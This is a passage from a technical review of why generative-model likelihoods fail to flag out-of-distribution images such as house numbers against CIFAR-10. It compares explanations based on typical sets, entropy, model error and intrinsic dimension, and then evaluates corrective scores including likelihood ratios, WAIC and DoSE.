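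That lead occurred on the yeast dataset, the only one where the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, at 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.63. The flow scored below 0.6 on five datasets. Across all 47, it had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods, 0.02 above the runner-up, and it ranked ninth or lower on only 6% of them.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is lower dimension and weaker correlation between features. To support it, they estimate the number of directions in which the data really vary and divide it by the number of features. This ratio is at most 2% for four common image collections (0.4% for CIFAR-10) and ranges from 39% to 81% for the four tabular datasets they list as examples.

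The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but this means little without the corresponding percentage for the other 19. High dimension alone doesn't cause a reversal, since the flow still had an AUROC of 0.875 on InternetAds, which has 1,555 features.

The choice of anomalies could also explain part of the difference. The entropy identity implies that an accurate model gives anomalies a higher average log-density than normal data only if the anomalies are much more concentrated. House numbers meet this condition relative to CIFAR-10 if their visual simplicity reflects their entropy. Anomalies in a table, such as faulty readings or unusual patients, may often be more scattered than normal cases. Kim and colleagues note that the entropies are unknown for real data, so their experiments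 can't separate this possibility from the effect of dimension.

### Which data, models and inputs are affected

Models that score images by their pixels assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to in-distribution images when the OOD images are simpler. Likelihood scoring generally detects OOD images that are more complex than the training data, but it does little better than chance when the two datasets are about equally complex, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

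A barely visible change can move an input from one group to another. Like Kim and Yoon, Lu and colleagues found that slight noise pushes a flow's densities for SVHN images below those for CIFAR-10, so the same model would have looked like a good detector in a test on the noisy images. Lu and colleagues give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, with pixel values from 0 to 1. But the overall variance of the pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which fits a standard deviation, rather than a variance, of 0.0064. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

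Whether likelihood scoring fails depends more on the inputs than on the density model. Flows, autoregressive models, variational autoencoders and diffusion models all give high densities to simple images when they work on pixels. But Cook and colleagues' flow separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN well when it worked on a classifier's features.

Kim and colleagues also tested flows on features from ten image and text datasets. The flow did better than the six neural-network detectors they compared it with on nine of the ten. Its AUROC was 0.953 for CIFAR-10 features but 0.584 for SVHN features and 0.501 for film reviews, where the other detectors also did poorly. Using features can therefore prevent the reversal, but the anomalies may still be hard to find.

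Flows can also fail on non-image data. Kim and colleagues trained flows on samples from one normal distribution and tested them on another with the same entropy but a different mean. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 as they added dimensions, in some cases from 50 dimensions onwards. A correct density would separate the two distributions better with more dimensions, so the error must lie in the trained flow. Changing the network's activation function, the nonlinear step between its layers, removed the problem, and they did not see it in real data. The study did not test genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of closely related features, so whether the problem occurs there remains an open question.

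Likelihood scoring can also wrongly reject in-distribution images. A threshold that rejects the 5% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest density would reject mostly cluttered ones, even if their subjects were ordinary. Busy scenes would thus behave like the wide cluster in the two-cluster example, and objects on plain backgrounds like the tight one.

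## Why does likelihood scoring fail?

Compared with varied photographs, house numbers are like a tight cluster that is missing from the training data. Whether such a cluster should get a high density depends on where it lies. Suppose the training data contain only the wide cluster from the two-cluster example, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and the OOD inputs form the tight cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Members of the training cluster have an average log-density of −141.9. The table shows the OOD inputs' scores at three distances between the centres, under the correct density and under a model that wrongly puts 10⁻²⁰ of its probability on the tight cluster.

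| Distance between centres | Correct density: average on OOD inputs | AUROC | Slightly wrong density: average on OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −104.4 | practically 0 | −104.4 | practically 0 |
| 8.66 | −141.9 | about 0.5 | −118.6 | 0.01 |
| 50 | −1,354 | 1 | −118.6 | 0.01 |

Likelihood scoring fails when the clusters share a centre, even with the exactly correct density. When the centres are 50 apart, the correct density separates the clusters perfectly, and scoring fails only because the learned density has an error, one so small that the model would generate one OOD input in 10²⁰ samples.

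Researchers still disagree about which of these situations describes real images. The typical-set and entropy explanations assume that house numbers lie within reach of the training distribution. Other researchers place them far outside it, where only a mistaken model would give them a high density. *The Signal in the Noise* lists typical sets, model error and low-level image features as rival explanations.

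### The typical set

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for the house-number failure they had reported earlier. They argued that in high dimensions, the inputs a model generates are not the ones with the highest density.

For example, in a normal cluster with 100 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, the density at the centre is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a typical member. But there is very little volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁹⁹ while the density falls as e^(−r²/2), so their product is greatest at a radius of about 9.95. Nearly all samples lie between 8 and 12 from the centre, and only about one in 10¹⁵ lies within 5.

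The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-density is within some small amount ε of the entropy. For a normal cluster in d dimensions, this condition is

½ |d − D²| ≤ ε

where D is the distance to the centre in standard deviations. The typical set is therefore a shell of radius √d, which excludes the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that image models behave in the same way. Their Fashion-MNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, yet they never saw it generate one.

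If this is right, an unusually high log-density should be as suspicious as an unusually low one. Their typicality test takes a batch of inputs and computes

score = |average of −log q(x) over the batch − average of −log q(x) over the training data|

To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out data and take the 99th percentile of the scores. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged.

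| Model and training data | OOD data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 99% | 100% | 100% |

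The test easily detects house numbers and digits in batches of ten, but detects them much less often in pairs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are either all familiar or all OOD.

### What the typicality test misses

The test can't detect OOD inputs whose log-densities match those of the training data. PixelCNN's log-densities for letters almost coincided with those for clothing, so even testing images in batches of 25 did not help. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images. With Glow trained on faces, the CIFAR images scored as more typical than new faces, so no threshold could have separated them.

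The same thing happens in the example when the centres are 8.66 apart. The tight cluster then lies across the shell that contains the training data. A single-input typicality test with a threshold that rejects 5% of the training cluster would flag only about 0.3% of the OOD inputs.

Clustered training data cause another problem for the typicality test. The theory of typical sets concerns averages over many independent draws or dimensions, and a single member of a mixture need not have a log-density near the overall average. If both clusters are in the training data, members of either one are usually about 35 nats from that average, while the exact centre of the wide cluster is only 15 nats away. The test would therefore rate the centre as more typical than nearly every genuine member, even though empty, high-density centres like this one motivated the test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would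 miss about 87% of the faults near the tight cluster, slightly more than an ordinary density threshold does. It would also flag a batch of 25 ordinary inputs if they all came from the same cluster.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) question whether the typical set should define familiarity. They consider a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails in that set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size but raises its total probability, because all heads is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the sequence it replaces.

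Small size and high probability therefore don't single out the typical set. A better reason to be suspicious of all heads comes from the density ratio, since a stuck sensor, for example, would produce that sequence far more often than the coin would. But this is an assumption about the OOD inputs, and we can't derive it from the coin's distribution.

### Why no score works against every OOD distribution

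Zhang and colleagues prove that every score fails against some OOD distribution, even if the detector has access to the true in-distribution density p. For any score that assigns each input a single number, we can construct such a distribution by drawing inputs from p and replacing each with another that has the same score, chosen with different probabilities from p's. The replacements follow a new distribution, but their scores are distributed exactly as before. Any rule based on the score therefore flags the same share of OOD inputs as of in-distribution ones, so the AUROC is 0.5.

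The proof requires only that different inputs can share a score, which is hard to avoid when one number summarises thousands of pixel values. For a round normal distribution in the plane, the log-density depends only on the distance from the centre. If we create OOD inputs by sliding every point along its circle around the centre to a diagonal line, no log-density changes. A detector that checked whether points lie on the line would catch every OOD input, while likelihood scoring does no better than chance. The typicality test also fails because it uses only the log-density. The same construction works against a detector with two scores if each replacement input keeps both scores of the original.

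The theorem means that nobody can show that one score is better than another without saying which OOD distributions matter. A detector can still work well against OOD inputs of a known kind, and the theorem doesn't explain the failure on house numbers.

### Entropy or model error?

The entropy identity implies that even a perfect model can give simple OOD data a higher average log-density than the training data. When the two clusters in the example share a centre, the tight cluster's entropy is 69.3 nats lower than the training distribution's, and its divergence from that distribution is 31.8 nats. Its average log-density is therefore 69.3 − 31.8 = 37.5 nats higher than the training data's.

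This account predicts that the density of simple images falls as their entropy rises, and the density of house-number images did fall when Kim and Yoon added noise to them. They also gave the flow pure noise instead of the image, using a separate pretrained network to make the noise stronger for images that looked less like the training data. The flow then detected OOD images about as well as when it received the images with the noise added.

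Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not image content, determines the ranking. But in this test the pretrained network had already estimated how familiar each image was, and the flow only had to assign lower density to stronger noise. Noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours and spreads the data into more dimensions, so other explanations of the failure predict the same result. Neither experiment shows that the flow's density is correct.

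The entropy account works only if the divergence of the OOD data from the training distribution is finite. But Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number. The divergence would then be infinite, and a perfect model would give house numbers zero density. No change of coordinates could make that density positive. Under this assumption, every high score for a house number is a model error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is untestable.

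They also explain how a good model can rank OOD images above genuine ones. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and there are 10,000 OOD images. If a model moves 1% of its probability to the OOD images, each of them has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each genuine image has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every OOD image ranks higher. The average log-probability of genuine images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, which lowers that average by only 0.0001 nats.

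For real images the amounts could be far smaller. Glow trained on SVHN scores house numbers only 0.33 bits per value better than Glow trained on CIFAR-10, or about 1,020 bits per image. A model could therefore match the CIFAR-10 model's density on house numbers by giving the SVHN model's distribution a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁷. No one could detect a weight that small from samples or held-out likelihood. This also explains why the CIFAR-10 model doesn't generate house numbers even though it gives them a high density.

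Zhang and colleagues' other arguments against overlap between the two distributions are weaker. They prove that if the distributions overlap at all, no detector can be perfect. But the unavoidable error may be negligible, since even two normal clusters with centres 50 apart overlap in this sense. They also show that under overlap, a wrong density, such as one proportional to the density ratio, can detect OOD inputs better than the correct one. This follows from the ratio being the best score, so it is no reason to doubt that overlap occurs.

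Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the density of one image collection while lowering that of a known OOD collection, and the flows learned to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that the density of in-distribution images could stay high. So the same kinds of model can represent densities that don't have the problem, but ordinary training doesn't find them. This doesn't prove that the original densities were wrong, because removing 10⁻³⁰⁷ of the probability from the OOD region has almost no effect on the in-distribution likelihood, whether or not that probability belongs there.

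The success of the typicality test doesn't settle the dispute either. If a model wrongly gives OOD images very high densities, flagging unusually high densities will catch them, whatever the true distribution looks like.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Model error alone does not explain why simple images benefit from it. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for a reason inside flows such as RealNVP and Glow. In each layer, a network uses some of the pixels to compute a shift t and a scale s for the others:

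new value = (old value + t) × eˢ

The log-density increases by the sum of the s values. But a large s also tends to produce large outputs, which have a low density under the base distribution. To avoid this, the network must predict the pixel, choosing t so that −t is close to the old value.

If the typical prediction error is r, the layer can stretch the residuals by a factor of about 1/r, which adds −ln r to the log-density. Halving the errors therefore adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per pixel value. In Glow, SVHN's log-density is about 0.75 nats per value higher than CIFAR-10's, roughly the gap expected if prediction errors were half as large on SVHN.

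Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so a network can learn to predict a pixel from its neighbours without learning what the picture shows. A small RealNVP trained on images of clothing could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits, which it had never seen. Large areas of one colour are especially easy to predict, so plain images get high densities.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, so that it could no longer use the nearest pixels. The first layer predicted poorly, but later layers reproduced the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing should not be able to do this unless an earlier layer had stored information about one half of the image in the other. The layers had learned to pass this information along to make later predictions easy.

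To limit this, they put a narrow bottleneck in each layer's network. The unmodified flow gave digits higher densities than clothing, but with a bottleneck of 50 or 10 numbers, clothing scored much higher. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the density of digits without lowering that of clothing. For faces and house numbers, the bottleneck improved the ranking, but house numbers still scored slightly higher.

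They also trained flows on 1,792 features from a classifier instead of on pixels. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features had an AUROC of 0.73 against SVHN, and the flows trained on SVHN and face features had AUROCs close to 1. Since 1,792 dimensions is still a lot, they conclude that high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But using features may also change the relative entropies of the collections, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of image content.

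These results show how a flow can come to favour simple images, and the bottleneck experiment is good evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly. But variational autoencoders and diffusion models, which have no such layers, also fail on house numbers. PixelCNN doesn't have them either, although it predicts each pixel from earlier ones, many of them neighbours. The broader claim that image models learn local pixel patterns therefore fits the evidence better than any explanation specific to one kind of flow. Kim and colleagues found that the failure is rare in tables of measurements, which also fits this claim because tables have no neighbouring pixels. However, the lower dimension of the tables would explain the rarity equally well.

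Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training likelihood can't determine which inputs are OOD. Given any density, they construct another that has the same values on all the training examples and arbitrarily high values on a chosen finite set of OOD inputs. The new density matches the original only in tiny balls around the training examples, and the remaining probability is moved to the OOD inputs. Unlike real models, it would therefore do terribly on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues' argument is stronger in this respect, because their slightly wrong model does almost as well on new data as the perfect one.

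### High density with almost no probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains the failure by the number of directions in which images can vary. An input's local intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the surface it lies on. For example, a point on a circle has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the circle lies in a plane. The paper uses the local intrinsic dimension of the surface around which the model concentrates its probability.

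They illustrate the idea with a model of three-dimensional data that has two normal clusters. The in-distribution cluster has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third, so it is nearly a flat sheet. The OOD cluster has a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, so it is nearly a line. The model gives the OOD cluster a tiny weight δ, but the density at its centre is higher than at the centre of the in-distribution cluster whenever ε is less than about σδ.

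With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the line is about ten times denser than the sheet at their centres, but has only 0.1% of the probability. Probability is density times volume, and the volume around each centre is proportional to

ε³ × (σ/ε)^(local intrinsic dimension)

The line therefore has one ten-thousandth of the sheet's volume. If OOD images lie on a surface of lower dimension than the training images, a model can give them a high density and still almost never generate them. The argument also predicts that the failure will not occur in the opposite direction, because an equally high density on OOD images of higher dimension would require a lot of probability, and the model would then generate such images.

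The connection also shows in how fast the probability inside a small ball grows with the ball's radius. As long as the ball is wider than the thickness ε, doubling its radius roughly doubles the probability inside it on the line and roughly quadruples it on the sheet.

Estimating the dimension from nearby samples would require OOD samples, so Kamkari and colleagues estimate it from the model. For a flow, they compute how strongly the map from noise to images stretches space in each direction around x, and count the directions stretched by more than a cut-off. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to x several times and record the directions in which the model would move the noisy versions. These directions point back towards the surface, so the number of independent ones estimates how many fewer dimensions the surface has than the image space. They choose the cut-off so that the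 estimates agree with those of a standard method on training data.

Their detector uses two thresholds:

- If the log-density is below the first threshold, flag the input.
- If the log-density is high but the local intrinsic dimension is below the second threshold, flag the input.
- Otherwise, accept it.

The table compares the AUROC of this detector with that of likelihood scoring, using the same flow or diffusion model for both.

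| Training data | OOD data | Flow: likelihood | Flow: two thresholds | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

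The improvement is very large for digits and house numbers, and the plots for the Fashion-MNIST flow show that digits have higher log-densities than clothing but lower dimensions, as predicted. However, Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC in a way that favours their method. For each false-alarm rate, they take the best detection rate over all pairs of thresholds, and finding the best pair requires OOD data. The second threshold can also be so low that it flags nothing, so the method can never score worse than likelihood scoring. The unchanged score of 0.987 in the last row is therefore partly guaranteed.

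On clustered data, the second threshold could have the same problem as the first. If one cluster of the training data varies in 8 dimensions and another in 12, a single cut-off on dimension would mostly reject members of the 8-dimensional cluster. In CIFAR-10, photographs of objects on plain backgrounds could form such a low-dimensional cluster.

Kamkari and colleagues assume, like Zhang and colleagues, that training and OOD images lie on separate surfaces, but they reject poor model fit as the cause. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because by their own account the model's density is high on a surface where the true density is close to zero. This is the kind of error Zhang and colleagues describe, in a region that has almost no probability.

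### Where a flow puts simple images

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, studied where images end up when a flow maps them to noise. They changed the complexity of CIFAR-10 images by averaging neighbouring pixels or adding noise, and made a second set of images by averaging random noise over blocks of different sizes. They passed both sets through five types of flow trained on CIFAR-10.

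In all ten combinations, simpler images landed closer to the centre of the noise distribution, where its density is highest. Three of the flows can stretch space by different amounts around different images, and these also stretched it more around simpler images. Both terms of the log-density are therefore higher for simpler images.

This explains why one form of the typicality test fails on house numbers. This form uses an image's distance from the centre of the noise distribution instead of its log-density, and checks whether that distance is close to the usual √3,072, or about 55.4. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images both land at about this distance, and the test had an AUROC of 0.48. Osada and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity pushes house numbers outwards, simplicity pulls them inwards, and the two effects happen to cancel. Even simpler images land too close to the centre, so the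 test detects them. Its AUROC was 0.9997 for noise averaged over the largest blocks.

The tight cluster 8.66 from the training centre shows the same cancellation. Its distance from the centre moves its members farther out, but its small width keeps them closer in, so they end up about 10 away, like the training data. In Glow, the log-density can still separate house numbers from the training data because it includes the stretching, which the distance leaves out. This fits Nalisnick and colleagues' results for batches of ten house numbers, where the log-density test flagged 100% of batches and the distance test flagged only 19%.

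The measurements are more convincing than the theory that Osada and colleagues offer for them. They propose an inequality of the form

(ε²/L²) × (1 − P) ≤ C × e^complexity

where P is the probability within a distance ε of the image's position in the noise, L limits how steeply the flow can stretch space there, and C is a constant. For a simple image, the right-hand side is small. The left-hand side can be small because P is close to 1 or because L is large, so the inequality doesn't require simple images to lie in a dense region. Osada and colleagues derive it mathematically only for normally distributed data, and otherwise base it on their observations.

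### How to test whether the density is wrong

The explanations based on learned features, local dimension and model error are compatible with each other and with Osada and colleagues' results, because they describe parts of one process. A flow learns to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works best on simple images. It therefore maps simple images towards the centre of the noise distribution and stretches space strongly around them, which gives them high density. These images occupy so little volume that they still have almost no probability under the model, so neither training nor sampling reveals the high density.

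The typical-set and entropy accounts can also be grouped together, because under both, a correct density can be higher on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones. They conflict with the model-error account only over the true density of the OOD images, which could be high for some collections and low for others. A large enough set of face photographs would contain some that are out of focus, so a correct density might well be high for blurred faces. Photographs of animals and vehicles seem less likely to include close-ups of house numbers, so a correct density is less likely to be high for those.

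A model's density is exactly correct for its own samples, so treating them as the in-distribution data tests likelihood scoring with a correct density. Kamkari and colleagues found that flows and diffusion models almost always assigned lower densities to their own samples than to OOD images. This happened even with models trained on handwritten digits, which correctly rank real digits above OOD images. Likelihood scoring can therefore fail on image-like data even when the density is correct, and Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence against poor model fit as the explanation.

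But the same experiment shows that the models fit badly. Real training images had higher densities on average than the models' samples, whereas the two averages would be equal under a perfect model. The one-sided test for smoothness then implies that the models have higher entropy than the data, at least if the samples follow the models' densities accurately. So the models are smoother than the data overall, even though they may have sharp peaks at simple images.

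Zhang and colleagues also trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The first model's density is the true density of those samples, so the second model's error can be measured on any image. With faces as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.96 for the true density and 0.98 for the second model's, although the second model fitted the samples worse (3.67 bits per value instead of 3.45). This contradicts Kamkari and colleagues' results, in which a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave faces higher densities than its own samples. They used a simplified, cropped version of the face collection, which may account for some of the difference.

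Neither experiment distinguishes a correct but uninformative density from a wrong one, because that requires a true density known to be low on simple OOD images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to give CIFAR-10 a high density and SVHN a low one, and such a flow could serve as the true density. One could draw samples from it, train an ordinary flow on them, and score SVHN images with both flows. If the ordinary flow gave SVHN a higher density than the samples, the failure would be a model error, since the true density is low there. If it gave SVHN a low density, model error would be a less likely explanation for the failure on real photographs.

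## Which corrections help, and what does each assume?

On images, a high density is poor evidence that an input resembles the training data, whether the density is wrong or merely uninformative. Researchers have tried dividing the density by a second one, combining it with other statistics, adding noise to the input, examining a model's internal responses, and estimating the density of learned features instead of pixels. Each approach replaces the assumption that OOD inputs are uniformly spread with a different one, and tends to fail when the new assumption is false. Most of these detectors score single inputs, but some need a batch.

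### Dividing by a second density

The best possible familiarity score is p(x)/r(x), but the density r of the OOD inputs is normally unknown. Zhang and Wischik show that many published corrections amount to this ratio with a substitute for r.

| Substitute for r | What it assumes about OOD inputs |
|---|---|
| A constant | They are spread uniformly |
| A model of a large auxiliary image collection | They resemble the auxiliary images |
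| A model of perturbed training images | They share the training images' backgrounds but not their content |
| 2 to the power −L, where L is an image's compressed size in bits | Images that compress well are more common among them |
| A model limited to small patches of an image | They share the training images' local patterns |

The perturbation method comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Ren and colleagues. They treat an image as a background B and some content S that occur independently, so p(x) = p(S)p(B). A second model g learns from perturbed copies of the training images, which keep the background but lose the content. If the two models give backgrounds about the same density, then

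p(x)/g(x) = p(S)p(B) / (g(S)g(B)) ≈ p(S)/g(S)

and the background cancels. Independence is a strong assumption for photographs, where ships usually appear on water. It's also hard to find a perturbation that destroys the content and leaves the background alone.

Serrà and colleagues proposed the compression method in 2019. Their score, as Zhang and Wischik give it, is

S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

One correction scores an image by how many bits the model saves compared with a general-purpose compressor. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 3.5 bits per value for a new CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 for an image of a house number. If a compressor needed 5.0 and 3.5, the savings would be 1.5 and 1.1, and the CIFAR-10 image would correctly score as more familiar.

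Many of these methods began as repairs for a failing density score. Zhang and Wischik object to that description. They consider the ratio the principled method, and scoring by density the special case in which the substitute is constant. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports their view of the score's form, but it can't show whether a given substitute is any good.

Zhang and Wischik's framework is also so broad that fitting it is no reason to prefer a method. Almost any score s(x) equals the log of a ratio between p and a substitute proportional to p(x)e^(−s(x)), provided that this substitute has a finite total. They use this construction to include detectors that flag inputs on which a classifier is uncertain. The density p then cancels, leaving only the classifier's uncertainty. The framework is more useful for showing what a method assumes, because one can check whether the implied substitute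 looks like the OOD inputs one expects.

### How the entropy cancels

The entropy identity shows what division achieves on average. For inputs from any distribution Q, the average log-density under the model m is −KL(Q‖m) − H(Q), and under a second density g it is −KL(Q‖g) − H(Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

average of log m(x) − log g(x) over Q = KL(Q‖g) − KL(Q‖m)

The entropy of Q cancels out of the average score, so simple images no longer gain an advantage just for having low entropy. The same happens with the compression score if the compressed size is close to minus the log of some density. If g is the true OOD density, the average over OOD inputs is −KL(Q‖m), which is never positive. If the model is also perfect, the average over the training distribution P is KL(P‖g), which is never negative, so inputs from P score at least as high as OOD inputs on average.

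With any other g, the order depends on how badly g fits each group. The ratio fails if g fits the OOD inputs much worse than it fits the training data, because KL(Q‖g) then raises the OOD scores.

The difference between clusters doesn't cancel completely either. Under a perfect model, the average score on cluster k is its divergence from g plus the log of its share of the data. Two clusters of equal size therefore get equal average scores only if they diverge equally from g.

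This example uses the same two clusters in 100 dimensions. Here g is a blurred copy of the data density, which a model would learn from training inputs with added noise. The faults are again centred on the tight cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the threshold rejects 5% of the data.

| Score | Difference between cluster averages (nats) | Accepted radius around the tight cluster | Faults missed |
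|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 69.3 | 8.0 | 84% |
| log p − log g, noise of 1 | 30.8 | 6.9 | 12% |
| log p − log g, noise of 0.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 0.1% |

Using the blurred density alone made detection worse, but dividing by it makes detection much better. The smaller noise works best here because it increases the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.71, close to the faults' 0.75, which makes g a good approximation of r.

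The same g doesn't help detect OOD inputs that sit inside a cluster. For a single round normal cluster, p and g both fall with distance from the centre, but p falls faster, so p/g ranks inputs exactly as p does. If simple images lie inside the distribution of varied ones in this way, a blurred background can't correct their high scores.

### What the ratios achieve on images

Kim and Yoon compared several scores using the same residual flow for each pair of image collections. The table gives the AUROC for five of their ten pairs.

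| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | With compression | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |

Both corrections largely fix the best-known failure, but the last row shows a case where the compression term makes detection worse. Likelihood alone already separates clothing from handwritten digits well, because clothing is more complex. The compression term raises the scores of clothing images because they take more bits to compress, and here it raises them too far.

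The outcome also depends on the density model. *The Signal in the Noise* applied the compression correction to a continuous flow trained on faces and tested it on house numbers. The AUROC was 0.077 instead of 0.800, which is worse than the 0.179 from likelihood alone.

Real auxiliary images can serve as a substitute for r in two ways. One can train a second model on them and take the ratio, or use them to change the first model. Zhang and Wischik describe a method of the second kind by Hendrycks and colleagues, which fine-tunes the model with the loss

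max(0, C − log p(training image) + log p(auxiliary image))

where C is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the training image's log-density is at least C nats above the auxiliary image's. According to Zhang and Wischik, real auxiliary images worked better than altered training images. They suspect that this is because real images overlap more with the OOD collections used for testing. If so, part of the gain comes from the choice of test, and it might not carry over to a hospital scanner with an unknown fault.

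### Ensembles of models

If the high density of OOD images is a model error, separately trained models might disagree about it. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train five models from different starting points and score each input by

WAIC(x) = average of log q(x) over the models − variance of log q(x) over the models

WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistical estimate of how much better a model fits its training data than new data. Its variance term penalises inputs whose density depends on chance differences in training. This assumes that models agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and that they don't all make the same error.

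Choi and colleagues were surprised that WAIC recognised house numbers as OOD for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, because in a toy example with a single normal distribution, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like the density, so it shouldn't detect inputs too close to the centre. They traced the success to the noise space, where the distance of house numbers from the centre varied more from model to model than that of CIFAR-10 images. On handwritten digits, with variational autoencoders, the gain was small for most OOD data (the AUROC for mirrored digits rose from 0.841 to 0.850), but for inputs constructed to fool the model, the AUROC rose from 0 to 1.

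*The Signal in the Noise* could not reproduce the disagreement. Five continuous flows trained on CIFAR-10 gave heavily overlapping variances for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and the AUROC was 0.332.

The formula has another weakness that could contribute to such conflicts. It subtracts a variance in squared nats from a mean in nats, so the balance between the two terms depends on the unit. Suppose the models' log-densities for an image have a standard deviation of 50 nats. The variance term then subtracts 2,500, enough to cancel the advantage of about 2,290 nats that Glow gives house numbers. In bits per value, the same standard deviation is 0.023 and the variance term subtracts only 0.0006, which barely reduces the advantage of 1.075.

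Models may also disagree about ordinary members of a small cluster, because few examples constrain the density there. WAIC would then penalise these inputs because they are rare.

### Density of states

The typicality test compares an input's log-density with the average. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask instead how common its log-density is among the training data, and ask the same of other statistics. Their method, DoSE, scores an input by

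score(x) = log f₁(T₁(x)) + log f₂(T₂(x)) + …

Each T is a statistic computed from the model, and each f is a smoothed histogram of that statistic over the training data. For a flow, the statistics are the log-density, the density of the noise the image maps to, and the volume term. Adding the logs of the f values treats the statistics as independent, although the log-density is the sum of the logs of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues also offer a version that models them jointly.

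A histogram has an advantage over an average when the data form clusters. In the two-cluster example, the average log-density falls between the histogram's two humps, where there are almost no data. DoSE gives log-densities in that gap a low score, so it would flag the exact centre of the wide cluster, which the typicality test accepts. With log-density as the only statistic, DoSE would still miss about 55% of the faults near the tight cluster, because their log-densities often match those of the wide cluster.

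The noise density can separate faults from cluster members. Suppose a perfect flow uses the first coordinate to tell the clusters apart and rescales the other 99 by each cluster's width. Members of both clusters then become standard normal noise. The faults become noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 in those 99 coordinates, so nearly all of them lie far enough from the centre to be detectable.

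Morningstar and colleagues justify the approach with an inequality. The share of ordinary inputs whose negative log-density differs from the entropy by more than ε is at most

(KL(p‖q)² + variance of log q) / ε²

Maximum likelihood reduces the divergence but does not account for the variance, which is large on clustered data. In the example, the variance is about 1,251 squared nats, so this bound guarantees that 95% of ordinary inputs count as typical only if ε is at least 158 nats, more than twice the difference between the clusters. The bound is loose, but it shows why a single average describes clustered data badly.

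### Making the likelihoods coincide

Changing the contrast of images can defeat these statistics. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of house-number images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The log-densities of the altered images had nearly the same distribution as those of CIFAR-10, so neither a threshold nor a typicality test on log-density could separate the two datasets. The same manipulation worked for almost all of their dataset pairs without any knowledge of the model's parameters, and it also affected more complicated scores such as likelihood ratios.

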